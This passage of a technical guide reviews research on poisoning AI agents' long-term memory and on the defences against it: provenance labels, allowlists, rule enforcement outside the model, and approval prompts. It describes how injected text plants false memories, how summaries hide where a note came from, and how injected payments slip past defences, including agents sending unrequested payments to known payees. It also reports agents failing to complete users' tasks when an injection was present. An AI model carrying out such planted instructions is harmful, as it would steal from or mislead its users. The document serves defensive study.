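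The developer could instead have a language model judge each note before the software saves it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested this kind of check on 1,227 memory attacks and ten language models. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's later response matched what the attacker wanted. One of the defences, a consistency check at the time of writing, gave these results:

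| Where the harm lies | Success without a defence | Success with the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In one openly harmful entry | 45.37% | 4.77% |
| In several entries that look harmless separately | 51.73% | 22.54% |
| In an entry that has no effect until a certain situation arises | 76.72% | 27.80% |

The check had little effect on ordinary work, lowering accuracy without an attack from 94.40% to 93.71%. But whenever a single entry didn't reveal the harm, more than a fifth of the attacks still succeeded. Checking one note at a time can't show what the agent will conclude from several notes together or how it will use a note later. Combining the check with others, including one when the agent retrieves its memories, reduced the overall attack success rate to 10.7%, from 62.55% without a defence.

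Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes an early version, Willison's Dual LLM pattern. One model reads the untrusted text but can't choose actions, and it returns its results as opaque variables. The user can read their contents, but the model that chooses actions can't. This prevents an injection from reaching that model, but it also limits which tasks the agent can do. An assistant could show the user an opaque note containing "prefers aisle seats", but it couldn't use the note to choose a seat.

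### How false entries get into an agent's memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues systematically studied memory poisoning in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (June 2026). They assume an attacker who can only place text in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. The attacker can't open the memory store, change the agent's instructions or send messages as the user.

The study identifies four routes by which agents write to long-term memory:

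| Route | What starts the write | What determines the content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction |
| Standing policy | Material that seems to fit a general order, such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement |
| Summarization | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarizing prompt and the model |
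| Learned procedure | A finished task that the agent considers worth repeating | The model's judgement |

An agent can save outside text to memory even when nobody has asked it to remember anything. A developer who assumes the agent saves only on request will notice only direct instructions, not the other routes by which text gets saved.

Dash and colleagues then list nine weaknesses that make these routes exploitable:

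| Where it lies | Weakness | Routes affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | It can't reliably separate instructions from data | Direct instruction |
| Model | It can't reliably tell which source a statement came from | Standing policy, summarization |
| Prompt | The policy on what to save is vague | Standing policy |
| Prompt | The summarizing prompt treats trusted and untrusted sources alike | Summarization |
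| System | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and storage | All except learned procedure |
| System | Text from every source shares one context | All except learned procedure |
| System | Outside text can influence when summarization happens | Summarization |
| System | Nothing checks a new procedure before storage | Learned procedure |
| System | An agent that refines its own procedures can build on a harmful step | Learned procedure |

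A gateway can add the two missing checks, and a developer can rewrite a vague policy in an afternoon. The model's weaknesses are harder to fix, because an assistant's developer usually didn't train the model and can't retrain it.

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to measure the danger. It has 3,240 attack cases in areas such as email, calendars and web browsing, and 2,997 harmless cases for counting false alarms. They tested OpenClaw and HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, with default settings and the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B.

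In each test, the agent worked on a task whose material contained an attack. A separate model then checked the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. It found one in an average of 50.46% of cases across the two agents, which is the attack success rate. The researchers then opened a new session and gave the agent a related request, with no further involvement from the attacker. An average of 41.05% of the successfully planted entries influenced the agent's response, which is the retrieval success rate.

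The second percentage covers only attacks that succeeded in writing to memory. The last column below gives an estimated share of all attempts, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results.

| Agent | Harmful entry stored | Stored entry changed later behavior | Both, as a share of all attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% | About 5% |
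| HERMES | 66.67% | 64.70% | About 43% |
| Average | 50.46% | 41.05% | About 24% |

The difference between the agents matters more than the average, and because both used the same model, their memory designs must account for most of it. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it summarizes once its memory reaches 2,200 characters, which outside text can easily trigger. It also loads its stored memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool, so a planted entry can remain unread. An assistant that saves and loads less will forget more of what its user wants it to remember, but it is much harder to poison.

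### Why injection filters missed ordinary-looking facts

Dash and colleagues also tested four filters that developers use against prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, detected 67.67% of the attacks and flagged 1% of the harmless cases. PIGuard detected 38.33% of the attacks, with even fewer false alarms. CommandSans and DataFilter each flagged about half of the harmless cases, which would make an assistant tiresome to use.

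The filters did worst on attacks that looked like normal information. Half of the attack types contained an explicit command or another recognizable pattern, and PromptArmor detected 84.44% of those. The rest resembled plain facts, records of past tasks or ordinary working steps, and PromptArmor detected only 42.50% of them. PIGuard's rates were 51.67% and 18.34%.

An injection filter looks for instructions aimed at the agent. A false statement about which office handles the user's invoices contains no instructions and is worded like a true one, so the filter could catch it only if it had the correct office to compare against.

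Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks didn't solve the problem. The retrained version detected 46.66% of attacks without obvious signs, but it detected slightly fewer of the others, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. An adapted version of PromptArmor performed no better than the original.

A cautious memory policy helped. On OpenClaw, attacks without obvious signs entered memory in 20% of cases, compared with 44% for other attacks. On HERMES, the rates were nearly equal, at 65% and 68%.

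These percentages may not carry over to other agents. The study used only one language model. In the email, Slack and web browsing cases, the researchers also gave the agent the attack text in a block labelled as untrusted, instead of having it fetch the text with a tool. An agent without that label might do worse. Still, the filters' difficulty with plain facts doesn't depend on the agent, and it supports the researchers' conclusion that defences should control what enters memory as well as screen what the agent reads.

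### Recording where a value came from

If the wording of a note can't show whether to trust it, its source might. A note with provenance could look like this:

```
{
  text:       "Hotel serves breakfast until 10",
  written_by: "assistant",
  sources:    ["web page"],
  saved:      "2026-12-01",
  expires:    "2027-03-01"
}
```

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for such records. Every entry should have an authenticated source with permission to write it, and an auditor should be able to trace the entry back to the original write through every summary and merger.

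Code outside the model has to fill in the source, because a model that has followed an injected instruction could attribute a web page's claim to the user. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, assigns the source by the channel the text arrived through. The channels are the user's messages, authenticated tools, the agent's own writing and untrusted outside material. The text's content doesn't affect the label, so a web page can't gain trust by claiming to come from the user's bank. However, the labels depend on people using the channels as intended. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the software will probably treat it as the user's own words.

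If the software records the source of each value, the developer can restrict untrusted material to fields that cannot trigger an action by themselves. On the standing list, only `notes` qualifies, because the other four fields take effect without any further decision. A note does nothing until the agent reads it and decides to act, which gives the software another chance to intervene.

| Source of the value | `language`, `timezone`, `meeting_length`, `dietary_needs` | `notes` |
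| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's message | Save if it passes the value rule | Save |
| An authenticated tool, such as the user's calendar | Save if it passes the value rule | Save with its source |
| A web page, email or other outside text | Ask the user | Save with its source, as information only |
| A mixture, or unknown | Treat as outside text | Treat as outside text |

Like SEAgent's rule on unverified information, these limits would affect some changes the user wanted, such as a time zone taken from a conference's website. In such cases, the gateway would ask the user to confirm the change instead of blocking it. A few of these questions a year seem acceptable, but they would quickly become annoying for a field that changed every day.

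Lowering the priority of untrusted notes, instead of restricting what they can do, also has a drawback. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Karunanidhi in which plain false statements got past content screening. Ranking memories by source could make the agent's answers accurate again, but a strong penalty for untrusted sources also excluded true information. Much of the useful information an assistant remembers, such as opening hours, comes from strangers' websites.

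### How a summary can erase the source

Agents usually save a summary of a web page rather than its exact text, and the software may then record the agent as the summary's author. Louck gives the example of an agent that reads a page containing a harmful instruction and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later, in an unrelated session, the agent retrieves the note and may act on it, because it looks like the agent's own conclusion and nothing connects it to the page.

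A summary can also change how certain a statement sounds. In PASB, a test described by Lin and colleagues, a user made a claim in one session and researchers questioned the agent in another. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less. An agent could likewise turn "I might be going off dairy" into "Doesn't eat dairy" without any attacker.

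Louck uses "laundering" to mean losing the record that information came from an untrusted source. This can happen when the agent summarizes the information, when a trusted tool repeats outside text, or when several untrusted entries seem to confirm one another. Louck proposes that the software bind an entry's authority, meaning its power to justify an action, to the entry's origin when first saving it. Anything derived from that entry inherits the least trusted origin among its sources. A summary of a web page therefore has no more authority than the page, however sensible it sounds. Likewise, a trusted tool's output has no more authority than any untrusted input the agent gave the tool.

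Before a payment, a change of setting or another consequential action, fixed code checks the value that matters most, such as the payee:

```
authorize(action):
    v = the value that determines the action's effect

    if no untrusted memory led to v:              allow
    if two independent trusted sources confirm v: allow
    if the user has approved this exact action:   allow
    otherwise:                                    refuse
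```

Suppose an email says that the user's plumber has a new bank account, and the agent saves this in a note. When the agent later tries to pay the plumber, the check finds that the account number came from an email. The payment can go ahead if, for example, the bank and a business register both confirm the number. More emails with the same number would not count as confirmation. The user can also approve the payment, but the approval works only once, for that payee and amount.

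Two trusted sources count as independent only if different organizations control them and they don't draw on the same data. In one test, Louck simulated an attacker who had compromised two sources with a shared owner. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time when the software only counted sources, and never when it also checked who controlled them. An attacker who compromised two independent sources still succeeded 67% of the time.

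Louck compared this design with other defences on eight language models. Every defence in the table allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed.

| Defence | Success of direct attacks | Success after laundering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging whether the text looks trustworthy | 0% | 68% |
| Following recorded links from each entry to its source | 0% | 47% |
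| Tracking untrusted data within one session only | 84% | 68% |
| Binding authority to origin | 0% | 0% |

In Louck's design, the software labels a summary when saving it, so it doesn't need to follow recorded links at the time of the action. Relying on those links looks similar, but it fails when a summary breaks the link and the software then assumes the entry is safe.

The zeros are less surprising given that the software in these tests knew the correct origin of every entry. With that information, a rule that blocks every unconfirmed action based on untrusted memory will block the attacks. Louck also had a computer check the rule in a small model of an agent's memory, and it found no violation in any of the 3,270 states the model could reach. This establishes the logic of the rule, but a developer still has to get the labels right in a real product. Louck acknowledges this and adds that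 a compromised trusted tool could attach false labels.

The design also leaves the agent's answers unprotected. A false note can't cause a payment, but it can lead the agent to recommend a bad hotel. Any upper limit on the harm `notes` can cause should therefore include bad advice, even if the software checks every action.

In *PerMIT* (2026), a related approach, the user confirms an exact value for use with a particular tool. Lin and colleagues report a machine-checked proof covering the integrity of actions in its single-user version.

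### Admitting only structured entries to trusted memory

Notes resist value rules because they are free text, so one solution is to make them less free. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, propose dividing memory into two stores. Summaries, tool outputs, outside text and the agent's own notes go into a candidate store, which the software doesn't load automatically. A candidate moves to the trusted store only if it meets all of these conditions:

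- It fits an approved structure.
- Its source may supply that sort of entry.
- It applies only where the policy allows, for instance to one user or one type of task.
- Its authority doesn't exceed a set maximum.
- It expires within a set time.

The model can propose an entry, but fixed code decides whether to promote it to trusted memory. Commands, tool permissions and standing orders don't fit any approved structure, so they stay out of trusted memory however they are worded. When the software loads a trusted entry, it shows the model a fixed rendering of the fields, not the original text.

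In the example record, "Prefers aisle seats" could become a structured entry:

```
{
  type:    "seat_preference",
  value:   "aisle",
  source:  "user",
  scope:   "flights",
  expires: "2027-12-01"
}
```

The ordinary value rules now work again. `value` can be "aisle", "window" or "no preference", so an attacker can at most use the entry to put the user in the wrong seat.

The developer has to anticipate each type of entry, though. A user might tell the assistant, "My father can't manage stairs since his operation, so check for a lift when he's coming along." No reasonable list of types would include that, but people want an assistant to remember such things. Zha and Wang concede that their method may make memory less expressive, which they call an "intentional security–usability tradeoff". In their tests on one agent framework, the full set of defences blocked every attack they had demonstrated.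 They report that normal work continued, but they don't say how many useful memories the rule rejected.

For `notes`, a developer could use both stores. Common preferences would become structured entries that the agent loads in every session. The remark about the user's father would stay in the candidate store as labelled free text, and the agent could search for it when planning a trip. The agent might sometimes miss the note, but a poisoned note would also have fewer chances to influence it.

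### The cost on harmless traffic

Nearly everything a memory defence examines is harmless, so even rare false alarms can affect more users than attacks do. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the effect of false alarms in a September 2026 study that included no attacks. An assistant read the first 150 turns of each of five long conversations, then answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran the experiment three times for each defence, a total of 2,250 turns each.

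| Defence | What it blocked or withheld | Extra tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for known injection phrases | Nothing | 0% |
| Provenance check | Nothing | 0% |
| Model that screens each turn before saving | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | 1.5% |
| Model that screens each memory when the agent retrieves it | 2.2% of the memories it judged | 3.0% |

The nine blocked turns were the same three turns, each blocked in all three runs. The sample therefore contains three false alarms in 750 different turns, which is weak evidence of how often a real user would see one.

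Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from any defence. The 95% confidence intervals ranged from ±2.4 to ±4.6 percentage points, so Bhowmik could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. For screening retrieved memories, the estimate was a gain of 0.6 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.6 to a gain of 3.8. Accuracy appeared to rise by 4.7 points when a model screened turns before they were saved, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit. Blocking a turn changed which memories the assistant extracted afterwards, and accuracy on one conversation changed by 9 points even under the provenance check, which blocked nothing.

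The accuracy figures also don't show a problem with screening memories at retrieval. The screening withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. In an audit of 50 withheld memories, only two had content that justified withholding them. Most of the others made no difference to the answer, because they were irrelevant or the assistant could answer without them. But a single omission can still matter to a user, whatever the average accuracy, for example if the assistant leaves their allergy out of a booking.

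The provenance check was supposed to block turns that didn't come from the user, but it wasn't really tested because the conversations contained no information about origin and the software treated every turn as the user's. The check could not have blocked anything, so its lack of drawbacks in this test doesn't show how it would affect an assistant that regularly reads web pages and email. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (November 2026) examines the drawbacks of provenance-gated memory across six language models.

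Louck's experiments suggest that the defence interferes much less with legitimate tasks when outside information can gain authority through confirmation by trusted sources. When Louck removed that option, the attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Louck had deliberately included tasks that required acting on outside information, so the drop might be smaller for an ordinary user. For the example record, the equivalent is asking the user before writing a value from a web page to `timezone` or `dietary_needs`. If the gateway refused such values outright, the user would have to enter them by hand.

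## What fixed restrictions prevent and what they cost

In 2026, several research groups tested rules that developers set in advance and enforce with code outside the model. They ran agents through simulated attacks and ordinary tasks and counted how many of each succeeded. Most of the rules restricted a tool's arguments, such as who may receive a payment or an email. None of the tests used a key allowlist for a user's profile, so their results don't predict how well such a list would protect the twelve-field record.

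In AgentDojo's simulated bank, a dedicated tool changes the password, so blocking that tool is the closest match to leaving `login_email` off the allowlist. Limiting payees is more like a value rule, because the agent can still make payments, but only to certain accounts. With any of these rules, the developer needs to know what harm the agent can still do through permitted actions and how often ordinary tasks require a forbidden one. The tests offer evidence on both.

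### Attacks on a fully compromised agent

In most tests, an attack reaches the rules only if the model falls for it, so a good result may reflect the model's resistance more than the rules. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), the test software instead inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate call, so the attacker's call reached the rules whether or not the model would have fallen for the attack.

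Muruaga's rules sort tools into broad types of action, such as reading, writing, deleting and sending. They forbid certain combinations, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the organisation. They also block actions that don't fit the task the user declared at the start.

The test covered 609 pairs of a user task and an attack, each run with and without the rules. Adding up the results for each type of attack gives about 488 successes without the rules, or 80%. The other attacks failed because the inserted call wasn't always enough to achieve the attacker's goal. With the rules, 18 attacks succeeded, or 3.0%. The main types fared as follows:

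| What the attacker wanted | Success without rules | Success with rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To send data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the suite | 0% |
| To change the bank password | 87.5% | 0% |
| To delete files or emails, or remove users | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| To alter calendars, bookings or scheduled payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Fourteen of the 18 surviving attacks looked just like permitted work. The tasks already allowed the agent to write, and it created a calendar event in 12 of the attacks and altered a scheduled payment in two. An allowlist likewise does not stop an attack that changes only permitted fields.

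The other four attacks deleted files because nobody had written a rule against reading something and then deleting. A key allowlist is less vulnerable to such an omission because it refuses anything not on the list.

On InjecAgent, another set of simulated attacks, Muruaga's full rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing one forbidden combination from the rules let 39.9% of those attempts through. Even the full rules allowed 60.4% of the attacks that needed only one harmful action. Muruaga's system doesn't check arguments such as the recipient or amount, and leaves those checks to other software.

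Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how much the detail of a check matters, using 33 variants of attacks:

| What the check compares | Variants it lets through |
| --- | --- |
| Only the tool's name | 27 |
| The name and, simply, the arguments | 18 |
| The name and, more carefully, the arguments | 6 |
| The exact actions the current task needs | 1 |

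By the same reasoning, a list of permitted tools that includes `update_record` protects very little until code also checks the keys.

The same researchers tried their strictest check with two small open models, running 156 attack episodes on each. One model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the other in 84%. The check let through 1.3% of episodes (about 2) for the first model and 7.7% (about 12) for the second. In their simulations, the attacks that got past this check put harmful content into permitted actions, such as a false statement in a report the user had requested.

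### Attempted, executed and diverted attacks

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into checks on tool calls. A language model drafts the rules from the policy, but the finished rules run without a model. Ordinary code repairs or discards drafts that couldn't work, such as one for an online shop that blocked every tool until the customer had proved their identity, including the tools for proving it.

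The system produced three rules for AgentDojo's bank. The agent may pay only accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. It may set a new password only if the user supplied it. It may make only changes that the user's own messages ask for.

With the open model gemma-4-26B and no defence, 134 of 288 attacks (46.5%) succeeded. With the rules, none did. The agent still attempted the attacker's call in 122 pairs, and the rules refused it every time. These attempts show that the rules blocked attacks the model had not ignored.

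AgentDojo's own score can also make a defence look worse than it was. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, and compared the attacks AgentDojo reported as successful with those in which a harmful tool call had actually run:

| Suite | Attack pairs | Reported successes | Executed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Slack | 105 | 11 | 0 |
| Travel | 140 | 8 | 2 |
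| Workspace | 560 | 2 | 0 |

All eleven Slack cases had the same goal, which AgentDojo scores by the calls the agent attempts, even though the rules had blocked all of those calls. Six of the travel cases only required the agent to recommend a hotel in its reply, so there was no tool call to check. In the two workspace cases, the conversation grew too long for the model, and AgentDojo counted the failed run as a successful attack.

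Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues found a similar gap in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). The attack success rate from AgentDojo was 0.9% for one of their rule sets, but it fell to 0.2% after they excluded attacks in which the rules had refused every tool call.

Even a count of executed attacks can leave out harm. One injected instruction in the banking suite is to pay the attacker and mention in the payment the account number of a friend the user had dinner with. In 8 of the 288 gemma pairs, the agent sent money to a known payee instead, nearly always that friend. The Llama agent made unwanted payments to known payees in 11 of 140 pairs, totaling $41,250. Four payments of $10,000 came from a task where the user had only asked a question.

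AgentDojo scored these attacks as failures because the attacker's account received nothing. The payee rule allowed the payments because the recipients were in the transaction history. The rule against unrequested changes should have caught them, but the code treated any payment to a known payee as requested. Keeping the agent from changing `saved_payees` would leave the same gap, because the agent could still pay anyone already listed there.

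In the banking runs, the agent changed the user's city or street in two of the 572 pairs tested with the rules, although neither the user nor the attacker had asked for this. An allowlist without `home_address` would have blocked both changes.

### How often the rules refuse useful work

A false refusal blocks a write that the user wanted. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) used a list of known payees to protect AgentDojo's bank, and clean utility fell from 100% to 80% for both models tested. The list refused one legitimate payment because the user had never paid that person before.

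Yu and colleagues found that the cost of their rules varied enormously between suites. The last column gives the change in percentage points and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes reasonably consistent with the result:

| Suite | Clean utility without rules | With rules | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | −5.0 (−20.0 to +10.0) |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | −8.3 (−20.8 to +2.1) |
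| Workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% | −22.5 (−37.5 to −7.5) |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% | −76.2 (−90.5 to −57.1) |

The intervals for travel and banking include zero, so the rules may not have caused any additional tasks to fail there, but they may also have caused a fifth of all tasks to fail. The loss on Slack is far too large to be due to chance.

They attribute the differences to how often ordinary work depends on something the agent finds while reading. A bank customer usually names the person to pay, but a Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted. The agent then has to open a link that wasn't in the user's message, which many attacks also try to make it do. A rule that permits only links from the user's own messages blocks both.

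*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a strict, fixed rule about where data comes from. Its agent writes a complete plan before reading any outside text, which already prevents most injections from changing what it does. The rule also rejects a plan if untrusted text would supply an argument to a consequential action. With this rule, attack success fell from 0.4% to zero, and clean utility fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The rule stopped about 53% of all runs before the plan could start.

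Finer rules can avoid much of this loss. Palumbo and colleagues compared two approaches with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In every configuration below, the software also reminded the agent of the user's request each time tools returned results:

| Rules | Clean utility | Executed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, only the reminder | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.3% |
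| Checks on the source of each argument and on what the user requested | 62.5% | 0.2% |

Checking individual arguments let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks as judging everything it had read, with about the same protection. Task completion was still about 21 percentage points lower than with the reminder alone.

Asking the user for approval can save some tasks that fixed restrictions would otherwise block. Muruaga's rules lowered task completion by an average of 13.9 points when they blocked every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. If Kodathala's system, aiAuthZ, had asked the user to approve the new payee, the payment could probably have gone through.

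False refusals are easy to miss when researchers compare a rule with another version of the same rule. One of Yu and colleagues' airline rules, based on the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified," also blocked changes of cabin class, which another part of the policy permits. The hand-written rules they used for comparison contained the same error, so the refusals appeared correct. The researchers found the problem only when they audited individual refusals.

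A key allowlist applies regardless of where a value came from, so the inconvenience to users depends only on how often they want to change an unlisted field. Restricting the sources of values for permitted fields would add to that inconvenience.

### What small samples and fixed attacks can show

Kodathala's 20-point drop came from a single refused payment, which implies that each model attempted only five ordinary tasks. The 95% interval for completing four tasks out of five runs from about 38% to 96%, and for five out of five it runs from about 57% to 100%. These ranges overlap too much to usefully estimate how far the rule reduces task completion. The reason for the drop is clear, though, because anyone who pays a new person will run into the same rule.

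In that test, no attack succeeded against either model, even with no defence. But each model faced only 20 attack pairs, so the result is still consistent with a true attack success rate of about 16%. The pairs also reused the same few tasks, so they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated attacks would.

The models still acted on some injected instructions. Kodathala reports that aiAuthZ blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including two password changes. A model can attempt part of an attack without achieving the goal that AgentDojo checks.

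The evidence that the provenance rule in *SPA* reduces task completion is much stronger than the evidence that it prevents attacks. Without the rule, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, all during the same banking task. With the rule, none of the 949 succeeded, but the 95% interval for that result reaches about 0.4%, close to the rate without it. With each of the 97 ordinary tasks weighted equally, the agent completed 51 without the rule and 27 with it, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance.

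An interval describes only the kind of attack the researchers tried. A real attacker can study a defence and adapt the attack to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on twelve defences that mostly try to detect injected text or make the model resist it. Original tests of most of these defences found almost no successful attacks, but attacks designed for them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

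Narisetty and colleagues then tried an adapted attack on rules enforced outside the model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without the rules and 4.2% with them. The adapted attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test used one hand-written attack and a weak model.

An attacker's ability to adapt should matter less against a key allowlist, because no wording in an email can add `login_email` to the list. A persistent attacker has to look for a fault in the checking code, another route to the field, or a way to exploit a permitted field. Testing of an allowlist should therefore focus mostly on these three possibilities.

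### Whether resistant models make a list unnecessary

Some newer models resist injection so well that a restriction may do more harm than good. In Kodathala's banking test, no attacks succeeded even without the payee list, and the list blocked a payment the user wanted. Kodathala accepts that the list made the agent less useful overall in that test. Many of the larger improvements in other studies came from older or smaller models, so they probably overstate how much the same rules would help the strongest models now available.

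*INFUSE* (2026) further supports this objection. It tested two controls outside the model on 200 matched cases per model and found no reduction in attacks distinguishable from chance. One of the controls also cut the share of tasks completed by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable figures. A defence that trained the model itself did reduce attacks measurably. *INFUSE* limits the negative result to its own adaptations of the controls, so it doesn't show that outside controls generally fail, only that a developer can't assume a rule will work as well in a new setting as in the original test.

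However, resistance varies between models. Kodathala gave 15 models eight scenarios based on real incidents with agents. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, but Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused only four. Among the models that completed the full set, the lowest refusal rate was 38%. Developers who rely on a model's resistance have to test again every time they change models.

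Attackers can also try more than once. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may do much better, but a low success rate for single attempts is not very reassuring if strangers can send the user as many emails as they like.

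An agent can also resist an attack without finishing the user's task. In Kodathala's banking test, which used a tiny sample, no attack on Fable 5 succeeded, but the agent completed none of the user's tasks when an injection was present, with or without the payee list.

A model that ignores every injection can still make mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested gemma-4-26B as an airline's customer-service agent, with no attacker involved. By their count, 66.3% of its writes broke the airline's written policy. In many of these cases, the agent had failed to get the customer's confirmation for each change, and the figure drops to 36.8% if one confirmation may cover several changes. With rules in place, violations fell to 2.6% of writes (3 of 116).

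Palumbo and colleagues ran the same airline tasks with three stronger models. Enforcing the policy raised the average share of tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5%, because the agents could correct themselves after a refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate, however, fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. The policy's rules contain far more knowledge of the job than a key allowlist does, so an allowlist would catch fewer mistakes, only those where an agent writes to the wrong field.

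Resistance to injection also doesn't protect against a malicious model. Muruaga's inserted calls are the best available evidence for this case, since they test the rules as though the model had already chosen to do harm. They don't show how a capable malicious agent would plan around the rules over many steps.

The invented record makes it possible to estimate how rare bad writes would have to be before the list became a net cost. The list lowers the harm bound from 300 to 15, so it can prevent up to 285 points of harm. In return, it interrupts the user about 13 times a year, with a question or a trip to the settings page. Suppose each of these 13 interruptions costs 0.05 points, a twentieth of the harm from a wrong language setting. The yearly cost is then 0.65 points:

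```
Cost per year              = 13 x 0.05   = 0.65
Harm the list can prevent  = 300 - 15    = 285
Break-even rate per year   = 0.65 / 285  = about 1 in 440
```

On these figures, the allowlist is worth having if a user would suffer a worst-case write more than once every 440 years or so without it. For a service with a million users, that rate means about 2,300 stolen accounts a year. If a typical bad write did only a tenth of the maximum harm, bad writes would have to be ten times as common to justify the allowlist.

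The same calculation can weigh against a restriction if users often need to change the field and the model rarely follows injected instructions. Better resistance to injection is therefore a good reason to relax restrictions on fields that users change often, but that resistance would have to be almost perfect before the agent should be able to write to `login_email`.

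## Letting the agent write more when a task needs it

A user tells the agent, "We've moved to 9 Harbour Road. Please update my address everywhere." The agent tries to change `home_address`, but the gateway blocks the write because the field isn't on the standing allowlist. The request is reasonable, and it covers more than the stored record, since a grocer, a pharmacy and a magazine also have the old address.

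The developer could handle such requests in four ways:

| Response | How long the agent can write the field | What the user has to do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widen the standing list | Permanently | Nothing | The risk remains after the move |
| Ask the user | For one write | Check each change | People approve without reading |
| Issue a temporary grant | For one task or a limited time | Approve once | An attack during that time can use the grant |
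| Let a model write a list for the task | For one task | Usually nothing | The model may allow too much or too little |

Widening the standing list is the simplest option, but it is the hardest to justify because the user needs this change only about twice in ten years, while the harm bound would rise from 15 to 25 for the whole period.

### What a useful confirmation shows

`home_address` is one of the fields for which the agent proposes a value and the user confirms it. A good confirmation gives the user enough information to spot a mistake:

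```
Change your home address?

  Old value:  14 Mill Lane
  New value:  9 Harbour Road
  Source:     your message, today at 10:42

  [Change it]   [Keep the old address]
```

As with provenance labels, code outside the model should fill in every line of the request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) recommends the same for requests shown to an agent's owner. A vaguer question, such as "The assistant wants to update your profile. Allow?", would look the same whether the new address belonged to the user or to a thief.

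The source is especially useful when the user didn't type the value. Suppose the user says the new address is in an email from the letting agency, but the agent takes it from a fraudulent email. Someone who has just moved may not know their postcode by heart, but they might notice that they don't recognise the sender.

The approval should cover only the change shown on the screen. If the agent then submits a different address, the gateway has to request approval again.

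### Why frequent questions lose their value

People pay less attention to approval requests as they see more of them, a problem called approval fatigue. The usual evidence is that users approve 93% of requests. Techlicious cites this figure in an article about Muse, Meta's personal assistant, and Parkinson and colleagues cite it to support their own proposal.

The figure originally comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. It describes how programmers responded to a coding agent's requests to run commands or modify files, and the article doesn't give a sample size, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people would approve a change of address.

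A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. If 93% of the requests were safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 93% of them. To measure attention, researchers have to include requests that people should refuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment and reports a newer approval rate of 97%. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

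The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. But the decline within sessions supports the idea that repetition wears down attention. The low rate at the start also suggests that asking less often wouldn't be enough by itself.

The type of question seems to matter too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently read the plans, though they may reject one because they dislike the approach rather than because it's dangerous. For the house move, the assistant could show one list of every address change it intends to make, instead of asking about each separately.

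The invented record would produce only about seven confirmations a year, but the same assistant may also ask before sending emails and making purchases, and the user could get into the habit of approving those. Tired users also turn the questions off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The developer shouldn't offer a "don't ask again" button for `home_address`, because clicking it would permanently add that key to the standing list.

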